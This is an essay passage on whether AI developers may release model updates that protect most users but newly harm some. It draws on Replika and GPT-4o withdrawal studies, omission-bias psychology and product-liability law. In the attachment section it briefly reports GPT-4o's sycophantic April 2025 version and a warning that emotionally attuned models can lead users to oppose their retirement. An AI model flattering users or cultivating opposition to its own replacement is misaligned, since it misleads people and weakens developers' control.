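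*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) before the update to 0.65% (63 of 9,721) after it. The share that requested or mentioned refunds rose from 0.10% to 3.30%. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, and 60 of them linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika.

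They then ran experiments to learn what causes such reactions. In one, 320 companion app users imagined an update and rated, on a scale up to 100, how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back helped, but people were still much sadder than when nothing had changed. Offering it when nothing had changed slightly increased mourning, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning rose from 13.9 to 21.4 even when the companion had only become better at understanding language, and to 40.0 when it could also love hundreds of other users at the same time. These updates were imagined, and reactions to real ones may be stronger or weaker.

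A newer study led by De Freitas covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. Boles (2026) reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that the team compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. De Freitas notes that the wording of a post isn't a clinical assessment, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average.

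*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, covering 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. For 19 of them, it analyses about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for unrelated trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these effects were larger when users lost the features that sustained the relationship, and when the company gave little help with the transition, such as letting people export their data or keep the old version for a while.

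These results can't show how often updates cause distress, because the researchers included changes other than shutdowns and lost access only if users had visibly objected. Just four of the 30 cases were changes to the underlying model. Most disappointment over a chatbot doesn't count as harm here, though a suicidal crisis clearly does. Half of the 30 changes had a safety or regulatory reason, so in those cases the company may have protected some users with the same change that distressed others.

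### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. Users protested within hours. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had "underestimated" how much people valued GPT-4o, even if GPT-5 was better in most ways. Within a week OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

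Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English #keep4o posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user who treated it as a partner in a creative business called its loss without notice "a huge blow". Many objected most to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to join a protest, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general.

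On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That small share is 1,000 people in every million, and free users could no longer choose it.

People who relied on GPT-4o in their private lives got the least time to adjust, with 15 days' notice. Business and education customers got 64 days, because they could keep the model inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers who build on OpenAI's models can get much more. In July 2026 the company gave them six months' notice of the removal of some older audio models, according to its *Deprecations* page.

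Some people who relied on an old model are still asking for it. In October 2026, the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026) described a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, so that people could keep using them without the company having to run them. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that in November, fans of a later model made similar complaints about its replacement.

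### What people are entitled to expect

Expecting something is different from being entitled to it. A regular customer may confidently expect a café to keep its prices, but the café doesn't wrong him by raising them. Anyone who argues that reliance gives the 200 a stronger complaint than the 600 has to show that the 200's expectation was legitimate, meaning that the developer owed it some respect.

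Suppose Nadia has driven her neighbour to hospital every Tuesday for a year. She never promised to continue, but she knows that he gave up his place on the hospital minibus because of her. One Tuesday she doesn't come, and he misses his treatment. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, she has merely failed to help him. He still has a complaint against her that other patients without a lift don't have, because she let him rely on her and then left him no time to make other arrangements.

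A developer can be in Nadia's position, since it sells subscriptions, encourages people to use the model for important tasks, and knows that some of them will stop using the alternatives. A user who no longer asks her pharmacist because the model has always been right has given up a protection. Without the model, she would still be asking the pharmacist, so a wrong dose takes away something she had independently of the developer. Kamm's argument that people have a weaker claim to what they have only through someone's help therefore applies less to her.

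The argument protects fewer people than the doctrine of doing and allowing does. Suppose 80 of the 200 newly harmed users have long relied on the old version's advice about their medication, and the other 120 are asking about a drug for the first time. Only the 80 have a claim from reliance. If each of their injuries counts as r unfixed ones, the new harms outweigh the 600 only when

80r + 120 > 600,

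that is, when r is above 6.

Nadia's case also suggests what the developer owes people who relied on the old model. Nadia may stop driving her neighbour if she tells him a few weeks ahead or helps him get back on the minibus. Similarly, users' reliance is a reason for the developer to give them notice, help them switch and perhaps keep the old version available for a while, but it gives little reason to keep that version for ever.

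Reliance can also help determine when a new version becomes the starting point, so that rolling it back counts as a new change. If reliance is what matters, this happens gradually, as people learn how the new version behaves and plan around it. An hour is too short for that, and a year is probably long enough.

### Expecting a model to change

A developer can reply that nobody should rely on a model staying the same. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, a month after GPT-4o, and by November it had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. After August 2025, GPT-4o's users in particular could not reasonably expect to keep it, since Altman had said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. They could still expect plenty of notice, because he had promised it, and it is doubtful whether the 15 days OpenAI gave them was enough.

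But if warning people that a product may change defeated every claim, a developer could escape all responsibility for reliance with one sentence in its terms of service. A better test is whether people could act on the warning. A business owner who knows the date of the change can try other models beforehand. A patient who knows only that "answers may differ" can't tell that her own dose is about to be wrong, so the warning does little for her.

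Giving people notice of an update can also cause harm by delaying it. If the 1,000 injuries under the old version and the 600 under the new one are yearly figures, waiting three months before release leads to about 100 more injuries. The developer can avoid much of that harm by releasing the update immediately and letting people return to the old version for a limited time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an arrangement of this kind for organisations. People who go back take on the old version's risks, which is easier to defend if they know the risks and no one else bears them than if, for example, a doctor is also choosing for her patients.

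### Attachment to something harmful

Some people rely on the behaviour that an update is meant to remove. GPT-4o's warmth was part of its appeal, though the sycophantic version of April 2025 took it too far. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. The paper also notes that nobody had previously published a measurement of whether the newer models were colder.

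The people who mourn an old companion may be among those it harmed. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study by the university's researchers, who followed the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users for a year before and after they first mentioned the app. The users' language came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than that of similar people. But Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a GPT-4o user who credited the model with help through anxiety and depression. A model may comfort one person and isolate another, or do both to the same person at different times.

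Doctors face a similar problem with patients who have become dependent on a sedative. The dependence is a good reason not to stop the drug overnight, though it doesn't justify prescribing it indefinitely. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a woman who considered herself married to a ChatGPT-based companion and was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Someone in her position has a claim to a gradual change and to support, even if the companion is bad for her. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

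That claim weakens when other people are in danger. If the old version encourages some users to harm themselves, keeping it running for another week so that attached users can say goodbye exposes others to that encouragement. The developer could still offer the attached users counselling or a way to save their conversations without leaving the dangerous behaviour in place.

### People the old model failed

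Like the 200, the 600 relied on the old version's advice about medication, and it injured them. If people can legitimately expect safe advice from a model, the 600 were as entitled to it as anyone else. The 200 have been luckier so far, and a run of good answers makes their trust more reasonable, but it would be odd if the 600 lost their claim to safe advice because they had never received it.

Also, only some of the 600 can work around old errors. A user who has seen the model confuse two drugs can check the label next time, but a new user hasn't seen that mistake. A patient whose doctor consults the model may not even know it exists, and can't work around its mistakes however old those mistakes are.

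Suppose an injury counts as w if the victim had no chance to see the error coming, and as 1 if she did. All 200 new injuries then count as w. If u of the 600 unfixed ones also came without warning, the developer should keep the old version only when

200w > uw + (600 − u).

If u is 100, the update fails only if w is above 5. If u is 200 or more, the update passes however large w is. So anyone who wants to keep the old version because its errors are familiar would have to show that more than two thirds of the people it would keep harming had a real chance to avoid those errors.

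## Why do people object to changes that help many and hurt a few?

Many people would object to injuring the 200 even if none of them had ever relied on the old version. Psychologists have studied such objections since about 1990, mostly by asking people about laws and vaccines, and some think the objections are reasoning errors. If they are right, the judgements about trolleys and hospital gas that support a λ above 1 may be errors too.

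### Six reforms

In *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, Baron and Jurney (1993) asked 51 people, almost all of them students, whether they would vote for each of six proposed rules and whether each rule would make things better.

| Proposed rule | Would vote for it | Thought it would make things better |
|---|---|---|
| Ban political candidates from advertising on television | 53% | 59% |
| Vaccinate everyone against an epidemic flu | 69% | 80% |
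| Make infected students gargle with an unpleasant mouthwash | 66% | 88% |
| Introduce no-fault car insurance and end the right to sue | 66% | 74% |
| Ban lawsuits against obstetricians | 49% | 54% |
| Double the price of petrol to slow global warming | 47% | 58% |

In 13.6% of cases, a person thought a rule would make things better but would not vote for it. The reverse happened in 2.7% of cases.

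The flu vaccine is the closest of the six to a model update. It would cut the share of people who get flu from 20% to 10%, but the vaccine would cause the remaining cases. If it gave flu only to people who would otherwise not have caught it, the break-even λ would be 2.

People can consistently vote against a rule they think is beneficial. Foot thought that hospital staff may not make a gas that would save five patients if its fumes would kill another, even though one death is a better outcome than five. Someone can also believe that a law would do good but that imposing it would be wrong. Baron and Jurney suggest that people judge situations like utilitarians but vote like deontologists, though they admit that this is too simple.

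Among people who thought a rule beneficial, expecting somebody to lose from it didn't reliably predict a vote against it. This held for all six rules, although for five of them most people did expect somebody to lose. Thinking the rule unfair predicted opposition to four of the rules, and thinking it violated someone's rights predicted opposition to three. The experiment had only 51 people, so it could have missed a modest effect of harm, and in a second experiment many opponents did tick harm on a list of reasons. In a third, with 249 people, those who opposed a rule they thought beneficial explained why in their own words. For four of the rules, the most common clear reason was that the rule took away a right or a choice. Harm never accounted for more than 19% of the explanations.

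Updating a hosted model also takes away users' choice if they can't keep the old version, and many #keep4o protesters objected to this most. A developer can meet that objection by letting people choose a version. The objection isn't a reason to set λ above 1, because it would apply equally to an update that harmed nobody.

### Vaccines that kill

Experiments on vaccination come closer to measuring λ. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe one they published in 1990. People imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They then gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would vaccinate their own child.

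A parent who wanted only to minimise the child's risk would accept any rate below 10. Most people answered well below 9, and the average answer among these reluctant people was about 5. They would accept one vaccine death only if it prevented about two flu deaths, a λ of roughly 2. Some would accept no vaccine deaths at all, which no finite λ can represent.

The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said that the children the vaccine killed would have died of flu anyway. People therefore seem to have objected mainly to the vaccine killing children who would otherwise have lived. λ likewise ignores the 400 users whom both versions injure.

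*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1990 study) reports that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the deaths would fall within a "risk group". The overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group, so parents learned nothing about their own child. If users of a model react similarly, a developer that announces "some users will be worse off, but we can't tell who" may meet more opposition than one that reports only the average risk, even though every user faces the same odds.

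In *Blind justice*, Baron (1995) found similar reactions to policies. Some people refused to lower the cure rate for one group of AIDS patients to raise it by more for another, even when nobody could know who belonged to which group, so the change would have improved every patient's chance of a cure. These people would presumably also reject the random version of the update, although it makes every user safer. In another study, people refused to impose a loss on one group of farmers to prevent a loss to another group, even though they judged the prevented loss to be larger.

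People's choices also depend on whom they are choosing for. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu that kills 10% of people and a vaccine that kills 5%. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than those choosing for themselves. A developer's position is most like the medical director's. If users are asked what risks they would take themselves, their answers may therefore suggest a higher λ than they would want a developer to use.

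### How strong is omission bias?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. Critics such as Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that vaccination is too complicated a subject to establish a general bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) therefore repeated a simpler experiment from 1991.

In one of the study's stories, a tennis player hopes his opponent, who is allergic to cayenne pepper, will fall ill before their match. In one ending, he recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne. In another, the opponent orders the dressing unprompted and the player says nothing. In the original experiment, 10 of 33 people thought recommending the dressing was worse, nobody thought staying silent was worse, and the rest saw no difference.

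Those people had compared the endings side by side, but Jamison and colleagues showed each of their 313 participants only one ending of each story. Participants who read about a harmful action still rated it more immoral than others rated the harmful silence, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought the action was more intentional, which may explain part of the difference. A developer doesn't intend the injuries under either version of its model, so people may see less difference between releasing an update and withholding it.

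*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There was some evidence that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. That difference matters because λ is a rule for decisions, and Quinn's point about the police was that how much blame an act deserves does not settle whether it is justified. One also cannot convert 0.45 into a value of λ, because it measures how differently people rate two acts, not how many unfixed harms they would trade for a new one.

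The tennis player's action also does no good. Baron and Ritov found that the preference for inaction shrank or reversed when acting led to the better outcome. A developer that releases a net-positive update may therefore attract less blame than these experiments suggest.

### When some harm is unavoidable

People also become more willing to cause harm when they can't avoid causing some. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, asked 371 people to imagine being a doctor who could save money for cancer research by ending life support for dying children. One group could end it for one child, saving $60,000, or for none. Only 28.6% ended it. The other group had to end it for either one child, saving $800, or two, saving $50,000. In that group, 69.9% chose two, even though the extra death saved less than the $60,000 offered to the first group for one death.

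A trolley experiment gave a similar result when both the harm and the benefit were measured in lives. When people could avoid pushing anyone onto the track, 25.5% pushed one person to save three. When they had to push at least one, 38.6% pushed a second person to save only two more.

Berman and Kupor suggest that once people can't avoid breaking a moral rule, they want to make sure breaking it was worthwhile. They compare this to spending more on a project to justify the money already spent.

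If this carries over to updates, people who believe that the developer is already harming users with the old version should be more willing to accept the new one. The 400 users injured under either version might also make people more willing to accept it, because some harm is then unavoidable. But those 400 injuries are not a reason to prefer either version, so a critic of common moral judgement could fairly cite this as a case where an irrelevant fact changes people's answer.

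### Before and after the mistakes

Opinions about errors also depend on whether the errors have happened yet. For *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy (2024) ran six experiments with 3,484 American adults. In one, people read about penalties such as higher insurance premiums for reckless drivers. Each policy would wrongly punish ten people and let ten others escape a penalty they deserved, and participants could correct only one kind of mistake. Before the policy began, 53% chose to stop the guilty from escaping. After the mistakes had happened, only 13% chose to go back and punish the guilty, and the rest chose to help the people wrongly punished.

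Rewards produced a similar shift. Before a policy began, 43% chose to make sure deserving people got their reward, and after it began, 86% chose to help those who had missed out. Rude and Shaddy think innocent victims become easier to picture once they exist, although their measure of this accounted for only about 5% of the shift.

Suppose a bank is considering a stricter AI fraud detector. Its customers might accept in advance that the detector will lock some honest people out of their accounts, then demand a reversal when those people appear in the news. In that case, a survey before release would underestimate the later objections. The effect faded when Rude and Shaddy described a programme that only measured water use, with nobody to punish or reward, so it may not apply to medication advice, where nobody deserves a wrong dose. They also never asked people to choose between preventing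 a new error and fixing an old one, so their results don't show which one people consider more important.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is meant to discredit a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. The debunking argument against the doctrine of doing and allowing starts from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo 2024) describes in detail. In the experiment's scenario, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act, and there are two possible programmes. One group of participants read how many people would be saved, and another read how many would die.

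| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both groups faced the same choice. Kahneman and Tversky explained that they chose differently because each wording suggested a different baseline. People who read about lives saved compare the outcome with everyone dying, so they see the 200 survivors as a gain. Those who read about deaths compare it with everyone living, so they see the 400 deaths as a loss, and people take bigger risks to avoid a loss.

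Tamara Horowitz argued that the second wording makes the certain option look like doing harm, while the first makes it look like doing good and allowing some harm. If so, people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it may just be reacting to losses from whatever baseline the description suggests. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong adds that moral judgements also change with the order in which people read the examples, and concludes that these judgements are deeply unreliable.

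Other experiments also support the debunker. In one that Baron and Ritov describe, people favoured a change when they were told that it would happen by itself and that preventing it required action. People who follow this pattern would approve of an update that goes out automatically at midnight but object to the same update if an engineer had to press a button. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinion of a behaviour affects whether they class it as doing or allowing. So someone may say that an update does harm, rather than allows it, because she already dislikes the update.

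Wording has a smaller effect than the disease problem suggests. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Changing the wording shifted moral judgements by 0.50 standard deviations on average, but only 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. A shift of 0.22 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

The disease problem also leaves a gap in the argument, because both programmes are attempts to save people from a disease and neither kills anyone. The experiment shows that wording changes people's attitude to risk. This is relevant to the doctrine only if Horowitz is right that people think of the 400 deaths as harm done by whoever chooses the programme.

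### Asking about the opposite change

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it is already in place. In one of its examples, 60.2% of Californian electricity customers with a very reliable supply preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers were getting. Among those other customers, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

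The reversal test checks whether someone who thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity, such as human intelligence or lifespan, also thinks it would be bad to lower it. If she does, she must believe that the present level is the best one. According to an excerpt in *Reversal test*, that belief needs a defence because few of the possible levels can be the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

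Someone who opposes an update because she thinks the old version does less damage overall should also support switching back to it after the update. If she doesn't, her opinion of the damage seems to depend on which version came first.

Someone with a λ above 3 also refuses both changes, but not because she is mistaken about the damage. Bostrom and Ord's test doesn't show that she is wrong, because they apply it only to beliefs about consequences and leave open whether morality constrains how we bring them about. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlook a way to justify preferring the status quo.

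In their first experiment, Baron and Jurney asked the people who opposed each rule whether they would vote to repeal it if it were already in force. Depending on the rule, between 60% and 83% said yes, so most opponents disliked the rule itself. The others would have left things as they were, whether or not the rule was in force.

In the later experiments, some people voted on introducing the rules and others on repealing them. Whether the rules already existed made a small difference both times. Adjusted for how many people thought the rules beneficial, support was 58% for introducing them and 67% for keeping them. People might have taken an existing law as a sign that others approved of it, so the third experiment specified that the earlier vote had been very close and that the law had not yet taken effect. Support was then 63% for introducing the rules and 67% for keeping them.

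### Replies to the debunkers

Kamm answers the debunking argument with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes will soon reach a town and kill anyone who hasn't had the antidote. You are driving five healthy people to hospital to get it, and you will arrive in time only if you drive over another healthy person who is blocking the road. All six are well now, so death would be a loss for any of them. Yet it seems wrong to kill the one to save the five. Dislike of losses can't explain that judgement, because sparing the one leads to five losses instead of one.

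One could test people's opinions of updates in the same way. Suppose doctors are about to revise a recommended dose, which will make the old version's advice dangerous for 600 people who are now safe. The update would protect them but injure 200 others. If people objected to this update as strongly as to the original one, something other than loss aversion would have to explain why.

Kamm also denies that the correct baseline depends on wording. She says the baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Colombo has replied that this assumes a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing. Kamm's baseline is also hard to apply to a hosted model, because "not intervening" could mean leaving the old version running, in which case the 600 are injured at the baseline, or no longer operating the servers, in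 which case nobody gets advice from the model.

Colombo's view lies between Kamm's and the debunkers'. She thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight in itself but is a fairly reliable shortcut. People tend to say that someone does harm when her behaviour departs from the normal course of events, and allows harm when it doesn't. In ordinary cases, such as pushing a man into a pond, the departure usually comes with other things that matter, such as a bad intention or a broken social norm. The shortcut can fail when a case is unfamiliar, poorly described, or sets one norm against another, because reasonable people then disagree about what is normal.

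Model updates are unfamiliar in this way. If a company has replaced its model every month for two years, releasing the next version may be the normal course of events. Someone could then see withholding a finished update as the departure from normal, and say that the company harms the 600 by shelving it. For a hospital that has used one version for years, the update would be the departure. If Colombo is right, a developer shouldn't rely on either impression, but should look directly at what the shortcut usually tracks, such as how many people each version injures, how likely the injuries are and what the developer has promised its users.

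A successful debunking argument would remove one source of support for a λ above 1, but it wouldn't prove that λ is 1. Arguments that don't start from judgements about cases, such as Scheffler's argument about responsibility, would still stand. The debunking argument also wouldn't explain why equal harms should always count equally.

### What users think and what λ should be

None of these experiments asked about updates to AI models. A developer could survey its own users, asking half about a switch from the old version to the new one and the other half about a switch from the new version to the old one. Comparing the answers would show how much opinion depends on which version came first.

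Such a survey could also help predict how many injuries would result from lost trust. Suppose it suggests that 10,000 of the million users would stop following the model's sound medication advice after hearing about the new injuries. If 2% of them were injured as a result, those 200 injuries would cancel half of the update's net benefit. The developer should also ask how much trust it would lose if users learned that it had kept a version it knew to be more dangerous.

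The survey couldn't show what λ should be. If most users wanted new harms to count double, the developer would know what users would accept, but those users could still be wrong about how much the 600 matter. A majority might also vote for its own safety even when that puts other people at greater risk. If the new harms fell on users of one language, the 950,000 people who would gain from the update could outvote the 50,000 whose risk would rise ninefold.

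## How do law and regulation treat making things worse and leaving them bad?

Courts and lawmakers cannot wait for agreement about λ before dealing with harmful changes, and they have reached different answers. Some laws hold a product to a safety standard, so it matters little whether a fault is new. Others compare a change with what it replaces, and some compare total risk before and after. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with model updates in mind, so applying them to the million users takes some interpretation.

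### Bad updates and missing updates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, even if they weren't careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble counts AI systems as products, including those people use over the internet.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update or from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. Both exceptions apply only while the manufacturer controls the software, which it does for as long as it can supply updates, as the developer of a hosted model always can.

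The directive therefore gives someone injured by a bad update no better claim than someone injured because an update never came. Either has to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The 200 don't get a stronger claim from having been safe under the old version. The 600 can't win just by pointing to the finished update, because under Article 7(3) a better version doesn't by itself make an earlier one defective. Under a related American rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 407, an injured person can't use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, since companies might otherwise be afraid to fix their products.

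If a court found both versions defective, the developer would owe compensation for 1,000 injuries under the old version and 600 under the new one. This gives the developer the same reason to release the update as a λ of 1 would. But the directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, so a developer may keep the old version and pay the compensation.

The rule on missing updates matters most when advice becomes dangerous later, such as when doctors revise a recommended dose. If the advice was wrong from the start, the defence was never available. The preamble discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, so a court would have to decide whether the rule also covers outdated medical advice.

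It is also unclear whether bad advice counts as a product defect. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also just information. The injured user could reply that the chatbot produced the dose by running software, and that the preamble holds manufacturers responsible for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

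The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a screening model would have to bring a claim under a different law, whether she was rejected before or after an update.

The main reason for treating both kinds of fault alike is that manufacturers keep control of digital products after selling them. This is true of hosted models but less so of downloaded ones, and the directive makes some allowance for that. A manufacturer isn't liable for harm caused by the lack of a safety update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

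Products already on the market before 9 December stay under the previous directive, which dates from 1985 and doesn't mention software. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, points out that a later update may bring an older product under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Such a modification also restarts the ten-year period for claims. A developer could therefore face stricter liability for fixing a flawed model than for leaving it alone. This difference comes from lawmakers' reluctance to change the rules for products already sold, not from a view that new harms are worse.

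The directive also depends on national legislation, which was due by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a mid-2026 survey by another law firm, Reed Smith, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, so people in some countries may have to wait for these rights.

### Causing harm and failing to help

English and American judges start much closer to the doctrine of doing and allowing. In general, a stranger who watches a child drown has broken no law, however easy the rescue. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court distinguished "making things worse" from "not making things better", and thought this clearer than the traditional distinction between acts and omissions.

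The English Court of Appeal applied that distinction to several fire brigades in *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997). One brigade was liable because an officer ordered the building's sprinklers turned off and the fire spread. Another brigade left without noticing smouldering debris that later started a fire, and a third couldn't get enough water because it hadn't checked the hydrants. Neither was liable. The court gave some owners a claim and others none, rather than giving one kind of loss more weight than another, so no finite λ describes its decision.

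In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), Lord Hoffmann gave reasons for the law's distinction between injuring strangers and failing to help them. A duty to help would restrict people's freedom more than a duty not to injure, and a bystander could fairly ask "why pick on me?" when others could have helped just as well. Both reasons apply only weakly to the developer of a hosted model with a finished update, because the update would be easy to release and nobody else can supply it.

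The common law also makes an exception for people who created the danger, as the poisoner did with the teapot. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep in someone else's house while smoking, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Similarly, under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to limit it, even if the original conduct was blameless. A developer whose model gives out dangerous doses would therefore struggle to argue that it has no more duty to act than a bystander.

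This exception gives the 600 a possible claim, but it doesn't determine what the developer should do. Reasonable care might mean releasing the update, correcting it first, or switching off answers about medication. A court would consider the burdens and risks of each option.

*Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) shows that liability can depend on the baseline used to judge whether someone made things worse. A driver skidded on black ice, called the police and began warning other motorists. The police put up a warning sign but took it away when they left. Later another car skidded on the same ice and killed an oncoming driver. The UK Supreme Court held that the police weren't liable, because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. The result might have been different if the police should have known that their arrival would stop someone else from protecting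 motorists.

If a court took the same view of the update that drops a warning about overdoses, it would compare the user's position with having no model and find no new danger. Kamm and McMahan reach similar conclusions about people who withdraw their own help. The user would have a better case if the developer should have known that she had stopped asking her pharmacist because of the model.

American law on products already sold is more favourable to leaving them unfixed. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller may have to warn customers of a danger it discovers later, but it generally needn't recall the product unless the government orders it to. If it carries out a voluntary recall carelessly, it can be liable. By analogy, a developer could be liable for a careless update but not for failing to offer one. The law doesn't generally require recalls mainly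 because they are expensive, but that is a poor reason for keeping a hosted model in use, since its developer can replace it for everyone at once.

### A right to leave

Another European law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, protects consumers specifically against changes for the worse. It covers digital services for which people pay money or, in most cases, provide personal data. Article 19 sets conditions for changes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract and consumers' reasonable expectations. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must pay nothing extra, and the company must inform her clearly.

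If the change worsens a customer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give her reasonable advance notice. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She does not have this right if the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

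A customer has the right to leave if an update harms her enough, even if it helps the other 999,999 customers. But she can't stop the company from releasing it, so this right is compatible with any λ. The 200 can leave while the 600 still get the update.

The directive also covers existing faults. Under Article 8, the developer must supply the updates needed to keep the service up to standard. If safe medication advice is part of that standard, the developer may owe the 600 a correction. That makes the update in the example hard to classify, because the retraining that corrects the advice also makes the service worse for the 200. And if the old version is unsafe, the developer may not be able to satisfy Article 19 by letting people stay on it.

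Article 19 exists because one side of a contract shouldn't be able to change the bargain alone. That concern fits people who subscribed for a particular companion or built their work around one model. The article does much less to protect someone who gets a wrong dose, because she may not know that the advice has changed until it injures her, and if it was her doctor who used the model, she has no contract with the provider to end.

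### Voting changes that leave minorities worse off

Section 5 of the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mainly in the South, to get approval from the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule. They had to show that the change would not deny or restrict anyone's right to vote because of race.

In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what that meant for a new map of council districts in New Orleans. Black residents made up 45% of the population and about 35% of registered voters, but voters elected no black council member between 1960 and 1970. The figures below, from Justice Marshall's dissent, give the black share of registered voters in each district.

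| District | 1961 map | Proposed map |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| B | 50.2% | 52.6% |
| C | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| D | 36.3% | 36.8% |
| E | 42.8% | 43.2% |

A lower court had rejected the proposed map because black voters would probably elect only one of the seven council members. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Section 5 was meant to prevent "retrogression", a change that left racial minorities with less effective voting power than before. The new map improved their position, so it satisfied Section 5, although it was still far from proportional.

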